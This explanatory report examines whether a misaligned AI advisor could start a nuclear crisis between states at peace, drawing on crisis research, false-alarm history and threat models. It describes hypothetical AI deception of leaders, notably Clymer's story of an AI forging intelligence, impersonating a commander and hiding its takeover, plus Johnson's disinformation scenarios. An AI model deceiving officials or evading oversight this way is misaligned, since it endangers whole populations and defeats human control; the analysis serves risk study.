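# Could an AI advisor create a nuclear crisis from peacetime conditions?

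## What would count as a nuclear crisis built from calm?

Governments have begun to use AI systems as advisors, which summarise, assess or recommend for officials or leaders but have no authority to order anything. Some people who work on AI safety worry that an advisor might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and that it might use its position to bring nuclear-armed states into conflict. There is no known case of this. People disagree about how far a misaligned advisor's influence would reach. Some think it could only worsen a confrontation that already existed for other reasons, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 or the war scare of 1983, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Others think it could create a confrontation between states whose relations are calm.

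The answer determines when the danger exists. The acute phase of the Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days. Suppose, as a pure illustration, that two rival states go through one such crisis every decade. They then spend about 0.4 per cent of their days in crisis. If an advisor can only exploit crises that already exist, governments could remove most of the danger by restricting AI advice during those few weeks. If it can also start from calm, the exposure lasts for as long as the system is in use. (That would not automatically make calm the larger danger. On these numbers there are about 280 ordinary days for every day of crisis, so the ordinary days add up to an equal risk only if each one carries at least 1/280 of the risk of a crisis day.)

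### What makes a crisis

The most widely used definition comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-running academic catalogue of crises between states. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, set three conditions, all of which a state's highest-level decision-makers must perceive:

- a threat to basic values;
- a finite time in which to respond to it;
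- a high probability of involvement in military hostilities.

These perceptions must come from a change in the state's external or internal environment. The trigger is the event after which leaders believe they are in a crisis. A nuclear crisis is a confrontation that meets these conditions, in which at least one of the states has nuclear weapons and leaders see a raised chance of fighting that could go nuclear. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a raised chance.

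All three conditions concern what leaders believe. A government could therefore be in a crisis over a threat that does not exist, if its top leaders believed in it. But alarm among analysts or generals is not a crisis until the highest decision-makers share it.

The project has a category of one-sided crises, in which one state perceives itself to be in crisis and its adversary does not. An earlier study by Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994. *International Crisis Behavior Data Codebook, Version 16* (Brecher, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2025) counts 512 international crises up to 2021, so the 109 would be more than a fifth of the total even over that longer period. In each of the 109, however, the adversary had said or done something that set off the crisis. The project's data on pairs of states are stricter and include a pair only if at least one of the two has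 directed a hostile action against the other. A false report that frightened a president for an afternoon but led to no action would not appear in those data.

An AI advisor has built a crisis from calm only if the two states start outside any crisis, leaders on at least one side come to hold all three beliefs, and those leaders would not have come to hold them if the advice had been honest. The last condition will usually be the hardest to establish, because almost any pair of states has some real grievance that a historian could later point to.

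### Three starting points

Two states have calm relations when they have no active dispute that either expects to be settled by force. Britain and France, for example, both have nuclear weapons, and neither plans for a war with the other. Calm does not require an alliance, and many states that have little to do with each other also qualify.

A standing rivalry exists when two states treat each other as likely enemies and plan for war, but are not in a crisis. Such a rivalry can be quiet for years. The United States and China fit this description in late 2026. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* gives the Pentagon's estimate that China had a little over 600 warheads through 2024 and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030. Diplomacy between the two countries was still friendly that autumn. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports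 that Xi Jinping described relations as "generally stable and improved" under Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The third starting point is an active crisis, and the standard example is the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962. Its physical and political causes were in place well before anybody advised John F. Kennedy on how to respond. In April 1961 the United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles, and it kept trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. It had also stationed nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1962 Nikita Khrushchev decided to put Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. His advisors argued over an air strike, an invasion or a blockade, and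 he announced a blockade on 22 October. American bombers went to their highest alert of the Cold War, and on 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American aircraft over Cuba. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Advice mattered a great deal during those thirteen days, and worse advice could have led to war, but Kennedy's advisors were responding to missiles that were already in Cuba. If anything, advice before the crisis had leaned towards calm, since American intelligence agencies had concluded in September 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base such missiles there.

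"Peacetime" can mean either calm relations or standing rivalry, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a person means. Leaders of rival states already half expect a threat and have forces and plans ready for it. A person can therefore consistently believe that an AI advisor could start a crisis between the United States and China in a quiet year but could never start one between Britain and France.

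### What an advisor can reach

"AI advisor" covers systems with very different amounts of influence. The most limited kind only answers officials' questions, and the officials decide what to do with the answers. It affects only the subjects that people bring to it.

An advisor has more influence if it also ranks, condenses or discards material before officials see it. It then affects which questions come up, and an official reading a summary can't easily tell what it leaves out. For example, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes missile-warning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. A good filter of this kind makes a false alarm less likely, but operators also come to depend on it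 for their picture of the sky.

Systems that can also act through tools, usually called agents, have the greatest reach. They can, for instance, query databases, send messages or run other software. An agent with no authority over any weapon may still be able to change the situation that officials later receive reports about.

In the most serious incident made public so far, the AI was a chatbot that an analyst consulted, so its reach was close to the minimum. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which follows a CNN investigation, gives the fullest account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot,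 which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command where the intelligence originated responded to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and a boarding might well have ended in a diplomatic protest. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was misaligned. It made an error, and people passed it on. The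 episode was also not fully in peacetime, since the United States was at war with Iran over nuclear weapons and its officers had every reason to look for nuclear cargo in those waters. It still bears on the question because the United States and China were standing rivals but not in a crisis with each other, and a chatbot's false statement brought the United States close to a hostile act against China.

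### Where governments stand in late 2026

Most of the public evidence on government use comes from the United States, where AI advisors are common in intelligence and planning but rare in the nuclear chain of command. In a June interview with the magazine *War on the Rocks*, defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. They mentioned only one nuclear application, cybersecurity for the communications networks through which a president would command nuclear forces.

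The US military already uses AI on a large scale outside the nuclear chain. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for speeding up military AI. A memo announcing it, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, promised leading models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". The main platform is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon has since added Grok and a military edition of ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile commentary on the programme. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people used the platform within five months. That figure includes anyone who has tried the platform and doesn't show how often its output reaches a senior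 official, which is what would matter for a crisis.

The terms of this access are in dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled that the administration had retaliated illegally, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*, a report on a new US military command for drones and robotic weapons. Neither the dispute nor the new command is mainly about advice.

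Use of the more far-reaching kinds of advisor seems to be growing, although the evidence is thinner. In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, still described military AI agents as a highly likely future development in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he regarded its arrival in neighbouring systems as "all but certain". A year later, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams wrote that governments were embedding agents in core functions, and that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She named no particular nuclear system, so her account is compatible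 with Scharre and Depp's. Filtering may be next, since Agahi reports that by November the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and pick out connections that analysts might miss.

### Why human control of launch leaves the question open

Governments have so far concentrated on one safeguard, requiring a human to decide on any use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan calls the agreement encouraging but notes that it is not binding.

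In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Later that autumn, in a joint statement from Shenzhen, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*). The statement did not mention AI, which only Trump and Xi discussed, between themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,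 Bessent says*).

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, extending from nuclear launch to every kind of major military action. The Chinese version is vaguer. According to the state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen observed at the end of November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly describes human launch authority in general as a broad principle that still needs operational safeguards.

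Even if every nuclear-armed state fully kept these promises, a misaligned advisor could still affect whether a crisis arose, because a crisis consists of what leaders believe before anyone considers a launch. Williams doubts that human control means much if the humans depend on AI-generated assessments, and Shanahan adds that they may not know AI helped produce what they are reading.

Diplomats have sometimes tried broader wording. In a 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" would cover advice, although the paper did not mention AI. According to Shanahan, the State Department put nearly the same phrase in a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final text.

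Even the wider wording might not achieve much. In the case of the Chinese ship, a human analyst put the question to the chatbot, a human sent out the report, and human commanders prepared the boarding. The boarding would have met the standard Bessent described if it had gone ahead. People also stopped it, so their involvement was worth having. But they did so by going back to the underlying intelligence, and a rule requiring human involvement does not oblige anyone to do that.

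## Who says it could be done, and who doubts it?

### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists already worried about catalytic war, a war between two states that a third party sets off on purpose. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, discussed the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. He listed it with accident, miscalculation and deliberate attack as a way a nuclear war could begin. In his account, a third country starts a war between the two major powers for its own reasons.

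The main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would do this, for example by exploding a bomb on American soil in the hope that Washington would blame Moscow. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, the political scientist Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many people thought such a plot unworkable. One reason, he writes in a summary for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, is that a terrorist group would be unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon.

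The plot has other weaknesses. A small state with a bomb would still need to deliver it without being identified. A superpower's first strike would aim to destroy as many of the other side's weapons as possible. A single explosion would look little like that, so the victim would have reason to wait and ask questions. After 1963, Washington and Moscow could ask them over a direct line. The plotter could also expect to be destroyed if either superpower identified it. Johnson points out that no catalytic nuclear war ever happened, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the superpowers never had an accidental or deliberate nuclear war either.

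Most of these objections are about the bomb, so they are much weaker if a third party can get the same result with false information.

### Johnson's case that it has become workable

Johnson argues that AI, cyber operations and fabricated media have made catalysis easier than acquiring a nuclear weapon. A third party could interfere with the data from early-warning satellites and radars, or with the news and social media that governments also watch. Because cyber operations are hard to trace, the same actor could deceive two states at once and let each blame the other. Officials already receive more data than they can check, and people in that position tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements. They also often trust automated systems too much (automation bias). If officials believe they have only minutes to respond, they may act before anyone finds the mistake.

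He illustrates the argument with three fictional scenarios:

- A non-state group runs a cyber operation against two states, and each takes it for the work of the other. One concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first.
- A third party floods social media and open-source platforms with false evidence that a state is moving its mobile nuclear launchers. The rival state cannot tell whether the evidence is genuine, its military presses for a response, and it launches what it thinks is a pre-emptive strike.
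- A state hires hackers to make a video in which one country's senior commanders appear to plan an attack on another. The hackers leak it into the second country's AI-assisted intelligence system. That country attacks, and the first one escalates because it fears losing its leadership and its chance to strike.

None of Johnson's three scenarios starts from calm. He introduces them all as ways to drag a "competitive nuclear dyad", a pair of nuclear-armed rivals, into conflict. He sets the launcher scenario in a period of heightened tension, which is either a crisis or close to one. The video scenario starts from a standing rivalry, although he adds a version that follows a terrorist attack with many casualties. The cyber scenario seems to need only a rivalry, but Johnson says leaders would blame each other without investigating carefully because they assume the worst during a crisis. His main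 real-world illustration, the 2019 confrontation between India and Pakistan, was also a crisis that had begun for other reasons. His example closest to calm is a false news story in 2016 that led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel publicly that Pakistan had nuclear weapons.

Each scenario also goes from a false report to a military strike in a single step, which is its least convincing part. Johnson acknowledges that the launcher scenario could end harmlessly, because other AI systems might expose the false evidence or the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomacy. But a crisis doesn't require a strike. If the false evidence convinced a government's leaders that they faced an attack within days, they would be in a crisis even if they then resolved the matter by telephone.

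The catalysts in Johnson's scenarios are people who use AI as a tool. The idea that an AI advisor might itself be the problem had come up a few years earlier, in workshops RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), one worry was that commanders would launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. A misaligned advisor would instead produce the false information itself, from inside the government it was misleading. In a later book, which the Arms Control Association reviewed, Johnson describes delegating decisions to machines as a continuum that includes having them inform a decision.

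### A story in which an AI does it

The fullest account of an AI starting a war for its own purposes is fiction. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Clymer imagines a superhuman AI called U3 that wants to take control of the world. He says the story is not a prediction, but that he finds it "disturbingly plausible", and he warns that his guesses about how such a system would behave are probably far off.

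By the time U3 tries to start a war, it has secretly taken over its developer's data centres, and copies of it are running in China, Russia and Israel. The United States and China are competing hard over AI, but they are not in a crisis and have agreed to limit the deployment of the most powerful systems. U3 forges evidence that China will invade Taiwan in three months, and after several weeks the CIA is sure of it. Meanwhile, U3 gives China's leaders a false report that the United States plans to attack the supply chains of China's AI industry. They believe it partly because the United States has been strengthening its forces in the Pacific and producing more munitions. The story implies that the United States made these preparations in response to the false invasion warning, so deceiving the CIA gave China's leaders real evidence for the false report.

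About four months after the first forgery, U3 imitates an American commander's voice and orders a US ship to strike a Chinese base. The president is surprised, but he decides not to admit a mistake, and Congress authorises the use of force. The two countries fight a conventional war that uses up most of their long-range missiles in two weeks. U3 was aiming for a nuclear war but does not get one because national security officials become suspicious about how the fighting began.

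The war in this story starts with a forged order, which is far outside an advisor's role. But the crisis starts earlier, when forged intelligence convinces American leaders that China, until then a rival, will invade Taiwan within three months. An advisor would not need the forged order to create that crisis.

The advisor would, however, need much of U3's access. U3 plants its evidence inside the Chinese government, where an American informant finds it, so the CIA's human sources appear to confirm the lie. If an advisor could only slant its own summaries in Washington, those sources would report no invasion plan. Clymer also doesn't explain why American satellites fail to cast doubt on the warning, even though an invasion of Taiwan would require a large and visible build-up of ships and troops. He shows how the steps could fit together, but because he decides what every character believes,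 the story can't show how likely each step is.

### Dumbacher on deception that lasts for minutes

Dumbacher (2025) describes a much faster route in the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*. She is a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She notes that a US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone. An American land-based missile reaches its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. The United States and Russia both keep forces ready to launch as soon as they detect an incoming attack, which could leave a leader only minutes to judge whether the attack is real. Dumbacher concludes that deceiving a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

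Dumbacher sees two ways this could happen. A leader might see a deepfake (a convincing but false video, image or recording) on a personal phone. Or an AI system that interprets warning data or intelligence might report an attack or mobilisation that is not happening. The second is close to the case of an AI advisor, although she is considering errors rather than misalignment. She also cites research suggesting that people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output when they should check it, even on national security.

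Some of Dumbacher's examples could happen in peacetime. A president who had seen a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an American ally. Rivals hold tests and exercises in peacetime, so a deceiver could misrepresent a real event rather than invent everything. The actual deepfakes she describes are weaker evidence about peacetime, because both circulated during the war in Ukraine. One from 2022 showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and another from 2023 led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. She mentions no government decision that followed from either.

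It would also be hard to turn a few minutes of deception into a crisis. A false report that missiles are in the air can be believed for about half an hour at most, because by then real missiles would have landed. That is long enough for a leader to order a catastrophic launch. But if the leader waits, the report will soon be disproved, leaving little to sustain a confrontation unless somebody has already taken a visible step such as putting bombers on alert. Dumbacher notes that current American policy allows the president to wait, and argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because its forces could retaliate after an attack. A false report of a mobilisation could be believed for longer, but officials would also have more time to look for the troops.

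Officials would check a missile warning against satellite data, recent statements by foreign leaders, news and social media. A deepfake could do the most harm at this stage, by seeming to confirm a false alarm from a faulty sensor or a mistaken AI system. Dumbacher wants AI kept out of early warning altogether. She also suggests that future presidents might have to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence professionals a set time to validate the information behind it.

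### The argument that leaders will not listen to a machine

The most direct denial is a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). It argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and that politicians will not give up the most important decision of their lives. It reasons that leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one choose a nuclear war, and that authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

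The commentary adds that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding and striking moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

The commentary argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice "contrary to their own judgment". That is a good reason to doubt that governments will hand the launch decision to a machine, but, like the promises of human control, it doesn't address what leaders believe when they decide. A president who reads a false report about Chinese preparations and then personally decides to raise the alert level is still acting on their own judgment.

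The commentary also cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of Americans said people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". But the analyst in the Chinese ship case trusted a chatbot enough to circulate its answer. That episode is also hard to reconcile with the commentary's claim that the use of AI in the war with Iran confirmed none of the usual nuclear worries.

The commentary argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, faster weapons and misperception. It also accepts that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Its disagreement with Dumbacher is narrower than its title suggests, because both think that false information can reach a leader and affect a decision about war. The commentary treats this as one source of human error among several, and does not estimate how much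 such information could influence a leader who had no prior reason for alarm.

### RAND's harder test

RAND returned to the subject in May 2025 with *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. It looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, which excluded a global catastrophe or the collapse of society that left survivors.

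By that standard, the team ruled out nuclear war as an extinction threat. Even if an AI fired all the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive. Humans are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. These findings are about the effects of nuclear weapons, not about whether an AI could lead two governments to use them, which would be much easier than causing extinction.

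The report describes three ways an AI might bring about nuclear use, as summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*: a government deliberately builds AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI deceives the people who make those decisions, or an AI takes control of nuclear systems without permission. An advisor would mainly use deception, which the report divides into two kinds. "Soft" disinformation is messages about an adversary or politics that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, while "hard" disinformation is manipulated technical data or signals. Soft disinformation would suit calm conditions better because it works by changing what leaders think of another state. Hard disinformation can cause a sudden alarm, but leaders are more likely to believe it if they already expect an attack.

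Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that without any one of them it would fail. The list is useful for the smaller question, because a crisis requires only part of it:

| What extinction would require | Would creating a crisis require it? |
| --- | --- |
| The aim of causing extinction | No. An aim that a confrontation would serve is enough, and a persistent bias towards alarm might do it with no such aim. |
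| Control over key physical systems, such as the means of launching weapons | No, because a crisis depends on what leaders believe. |
| The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough | Yes, though for less time and from fewer people. |
| The ability to keep running without human support | No, unless the AI intends the crisis to end in a large war and wants to survive it. |

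The last row suggests that some AI systems would have a reason to avoid nuclear war, because an AI that depends on power stations, data centres and human technicians would be risking its own existence. Clymer deals with this by having U3 build hidden industrial bases before the fighting spreads. That risk would not restrain a system whose aims did not depend on its survival, or one that expected the crisis to stop short of war.

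Critics of the RAND report replied that extinction was the wrong test. They argued that those who seize power by force rarely kill everyone, and usually need only show enough strength to make the rest stop resisting. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The critics also pointed out that the full report treats the deception of people with nuclear authority as a serious risk, and sets it aside only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. They did not show that such deception would work, but they did show that the report's reassuring conclusion about extinction does not extend to a nuclear crisis.

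### What the two sides disagree about

None of these writers explains how an AI could turn two states with no serious dispute, such as Britain and France, against each other. Johnson writes about rivals, Clymer about the United States and China, and Dumbacher mostly about American fears of Russia and China. If they are right, an AI could create a crisis between existing rivals.

The two sides also mostly agree about who would launch the weapons, since even in Clymer's story a human officer approves the first strike. They disagree about how much access an AI would have to the information governments rely on. U3 can use many channels at once to affect what both governments see, while an ordinary advisor serves one government and is one of several sources. Clymer's premise will be more believable to people who expect copies of the same few models to spread through intelligence collection, analysis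 and briefing than to people who picture a chatbot on an analyst's desk. The disagreement is partly about which AI systems governments will install, so it should become easier to settle as they install them.

The chance of detection depends partly on how long the route takes. Dumbacher's takes minutes, so there may be no time to check anything, but in calm times hardly any report except a missile warning would force a leader to decide that quickly. Clymer's takes months, which gives officials more opportunities to compare the false reports with other evidence. Anyone who thinks an AI could build a crisis slowly therefore has to explain why those comparisons would fail. Discovery might also come too late to help. The president in Clymer's story learns at once that nobody authorised the strike, but he goes to war anyway because he does not want to admit it.

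The disagreement about leaders has the least evidence on either side. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that leaders are too sure of themselves to defer to a machine. Dumbacher worries that they may believe what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment. Both could be true of the same person, since a leader who ignores an AI's recommendation may also ignore an analyst who says a video is fake. Johnson cites research suggesting that members of the public accept a fake mainly because it fits what they already believe, not because they are gullible. If heads of government are similar, they would find a false report of hostile plans much more persuasive about a rival than about a friendly state.

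## Why is a leader harder to alarm in calm times?

A false report about a friendly state would persuade fewer people, for a statistical reason as well as a psychological one. People weigh new evidence against what they already believe, so someone who thinks an attack is almost impossible needs much more evidence than someone who already fears one.

### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how much more. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99:

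*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The old odds express the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a type of report would arrive on 50 per cent of the days before a real attack but on 5 per cent of other days, its ratio is 10.

In an example with invented numbers, a leader in calm times puts the probability of an imminent attack at 1 in 100,000, while a leader in a crisis puts it at 1 in 100. Both then receive three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, so the combined ratio is 1,000.

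| | Calm (prior of 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (prior of 1 in 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after the three reports | about 1% | about 91% |
| Ratio needed to reach even odds | about 100,000 | 99 |
| Ratio needed to reach 5% | about 5,300 | about 5 |

The last row matters because leaders take some steps before the odds reach even. A president might well raise the alert level at a probability of 5 per cent. But the lower threshold reduces the evidence each leader needs by the same factor, so the leader in calm times still needs evidence about 1,000 times as strong. If each report has a ratio of 10, that leader needs four reports, while the leader in a crisis needs only one.

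A leader who put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 every day would expect one about every 270 years. That prior is not especially low, and might suit a quiet rivalry. The prior between Britain and France would be far lower, and each further factor of ten would take one more such report to overcome.

### Six false alarms

Records of false missile warnings give some idea of whether officials reason like this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) covers the American alarms up to 1980, and Pavel Podvig's research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reconstructs the events of June 1980 minute by minute. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains the Soviet alarm of 1983. Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, compare that alarm with the Russian one of 1995.

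| Alarm | Relations | What was reported | What settled it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule radar, Greenland, October 1960 | US–Soviet rivalry | A missile attack (the radar had picked up echoes from the moon) | Staff recognised the report as false | Short |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | US–Soviet rivalry, getting worse | An all-out attack (test software had reached the live displays) | Satellites and other warning systems showed no launches | 6 to 8 minutes |
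| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | Tense, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 2, then 200 missiles from submarines, and later 2,020 from land | Sensors showed no attack | 3 minutes to the first all-clear, 33 to the end |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Very tense | Five missiles from the United States (sunlight reflected off clouds) | The duty officer's judgement, then the absence of anything on radar | Minutes |
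| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Fairly friendly | A missile resembling an American Trident (a research rocket) | Tracking showed it heading away from Russia | Minutes |
| Hawaii, 13 January 2018 | US–North Korean tension | A missile heading for Hawaii (a state employee's mistake during a drill) | The US military had detected no launch | 38 minutes until a correction reached the public |

The alarm that seems to have reached the highest level came in 1995, over a Norwegian rocket, when relations were at their best. This suggests that calm is not the main protection, since otherwise alarms in tense periods should have gone further. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, know of no other case in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Chatham House is more cautious, because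 it is unclear whether Boris Yeltsin learned of the rocket within minutes or only afterwards. Norway had told its neighbours about the launch in advance, but nobody knows whether the message reached the right people in Russia.

The false alarm of 1979 is also evidence against the idea that officials dismiss such reports in peacetime. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs missile warning, saw what looked like a full Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was reportedly called at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then called again and told of 2,200. He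 was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call told him that other systems showed no launches. Robert Gates heard this account from Brzezinski and published it 17 years later, so the details may not be reliable. If it is roughly right, a senior official woken from sleep became nearly certain of an attack within minutes, even though there was no crisis under way.

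The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows how little the political mood can matter once a procedure has begun. Within about two minutes of the first false reading, Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but the numbers on the displays kept changing, and one falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. More than 20 minutes after the all-clear, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, and a Pacific command aircraft took off. The fault returned on 6 June and the crews started their engines again, although by then everyone knew the system was producing errors.

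Podvig blames the assumption behind the procedures, which was that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. He thinks it dominated both the checklists and the judgement of the people using them. In the odds calculation, the organisation had a high prior, or at least a very low threshold for acting, and neither changed from week to week with the state of diplomacy. The forces under a calm president may therefore still be quick to act on a warning.

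The 1983 alarm came in one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite warning centre, later said he had put the odds of a real attack at "50/50", but he still reported a false alarm. Part of his reasoning was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. This concerns the likelihood ratio more than the prior, because a real attack would be very unlikely to produce a report of only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new and had a history of failures. The radars would have detected real missiles only about 15 minutes after the satellites did, and Physics Today notes that they showed nothing unusual.

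Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that a different person, or an AI-directed centre, might have taken the same five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. A small salvo is strong evidence against an all-out attack but much weaker evidence against a strike on the leadership. An advisor that explains evidence to officials can therefore affect the likelihood ratio they use without inventing any evidence.

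Independent channels seem to explain more of these outcomes than calm does. These are sources whose errors don't depend on those of the source being checked. The 1979 and 1980 alarms ended because satellite and radar data didn't match the displays. Calm may still have helped. In 1960, Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which made an attack that day hard to believe. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in work cited by the National Security Archive, that serious tension in 1979 or 1980 would have made officials jumpier, and that they might have launched bombers or worse. That is plausible, but we can't tell how large the effect is from six alarms that all ended safely.

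As long as other sensors were working, a leader would probably find out quickly that a report of missiles in the air was false, whether relations were calm or tense, but radar can't show that a report about another government's intentions is false.

### A model of calm and crisis

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm in calm and in tense periods. In the American procedure they describe, duty officers confer when one sensor gives a warning. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, a threat assessment conference follows, and the president is brought in if confidence is high at that stage. The model multiplies the yearly rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the president and by the chance that the president then launches.

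The analysis uses two assumptions about when leaders might act on a false alarm. Under "Danger Calm", they might do so even when relations are relaxed. Under "Safe Calm", they would do so only in a crisis.

| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

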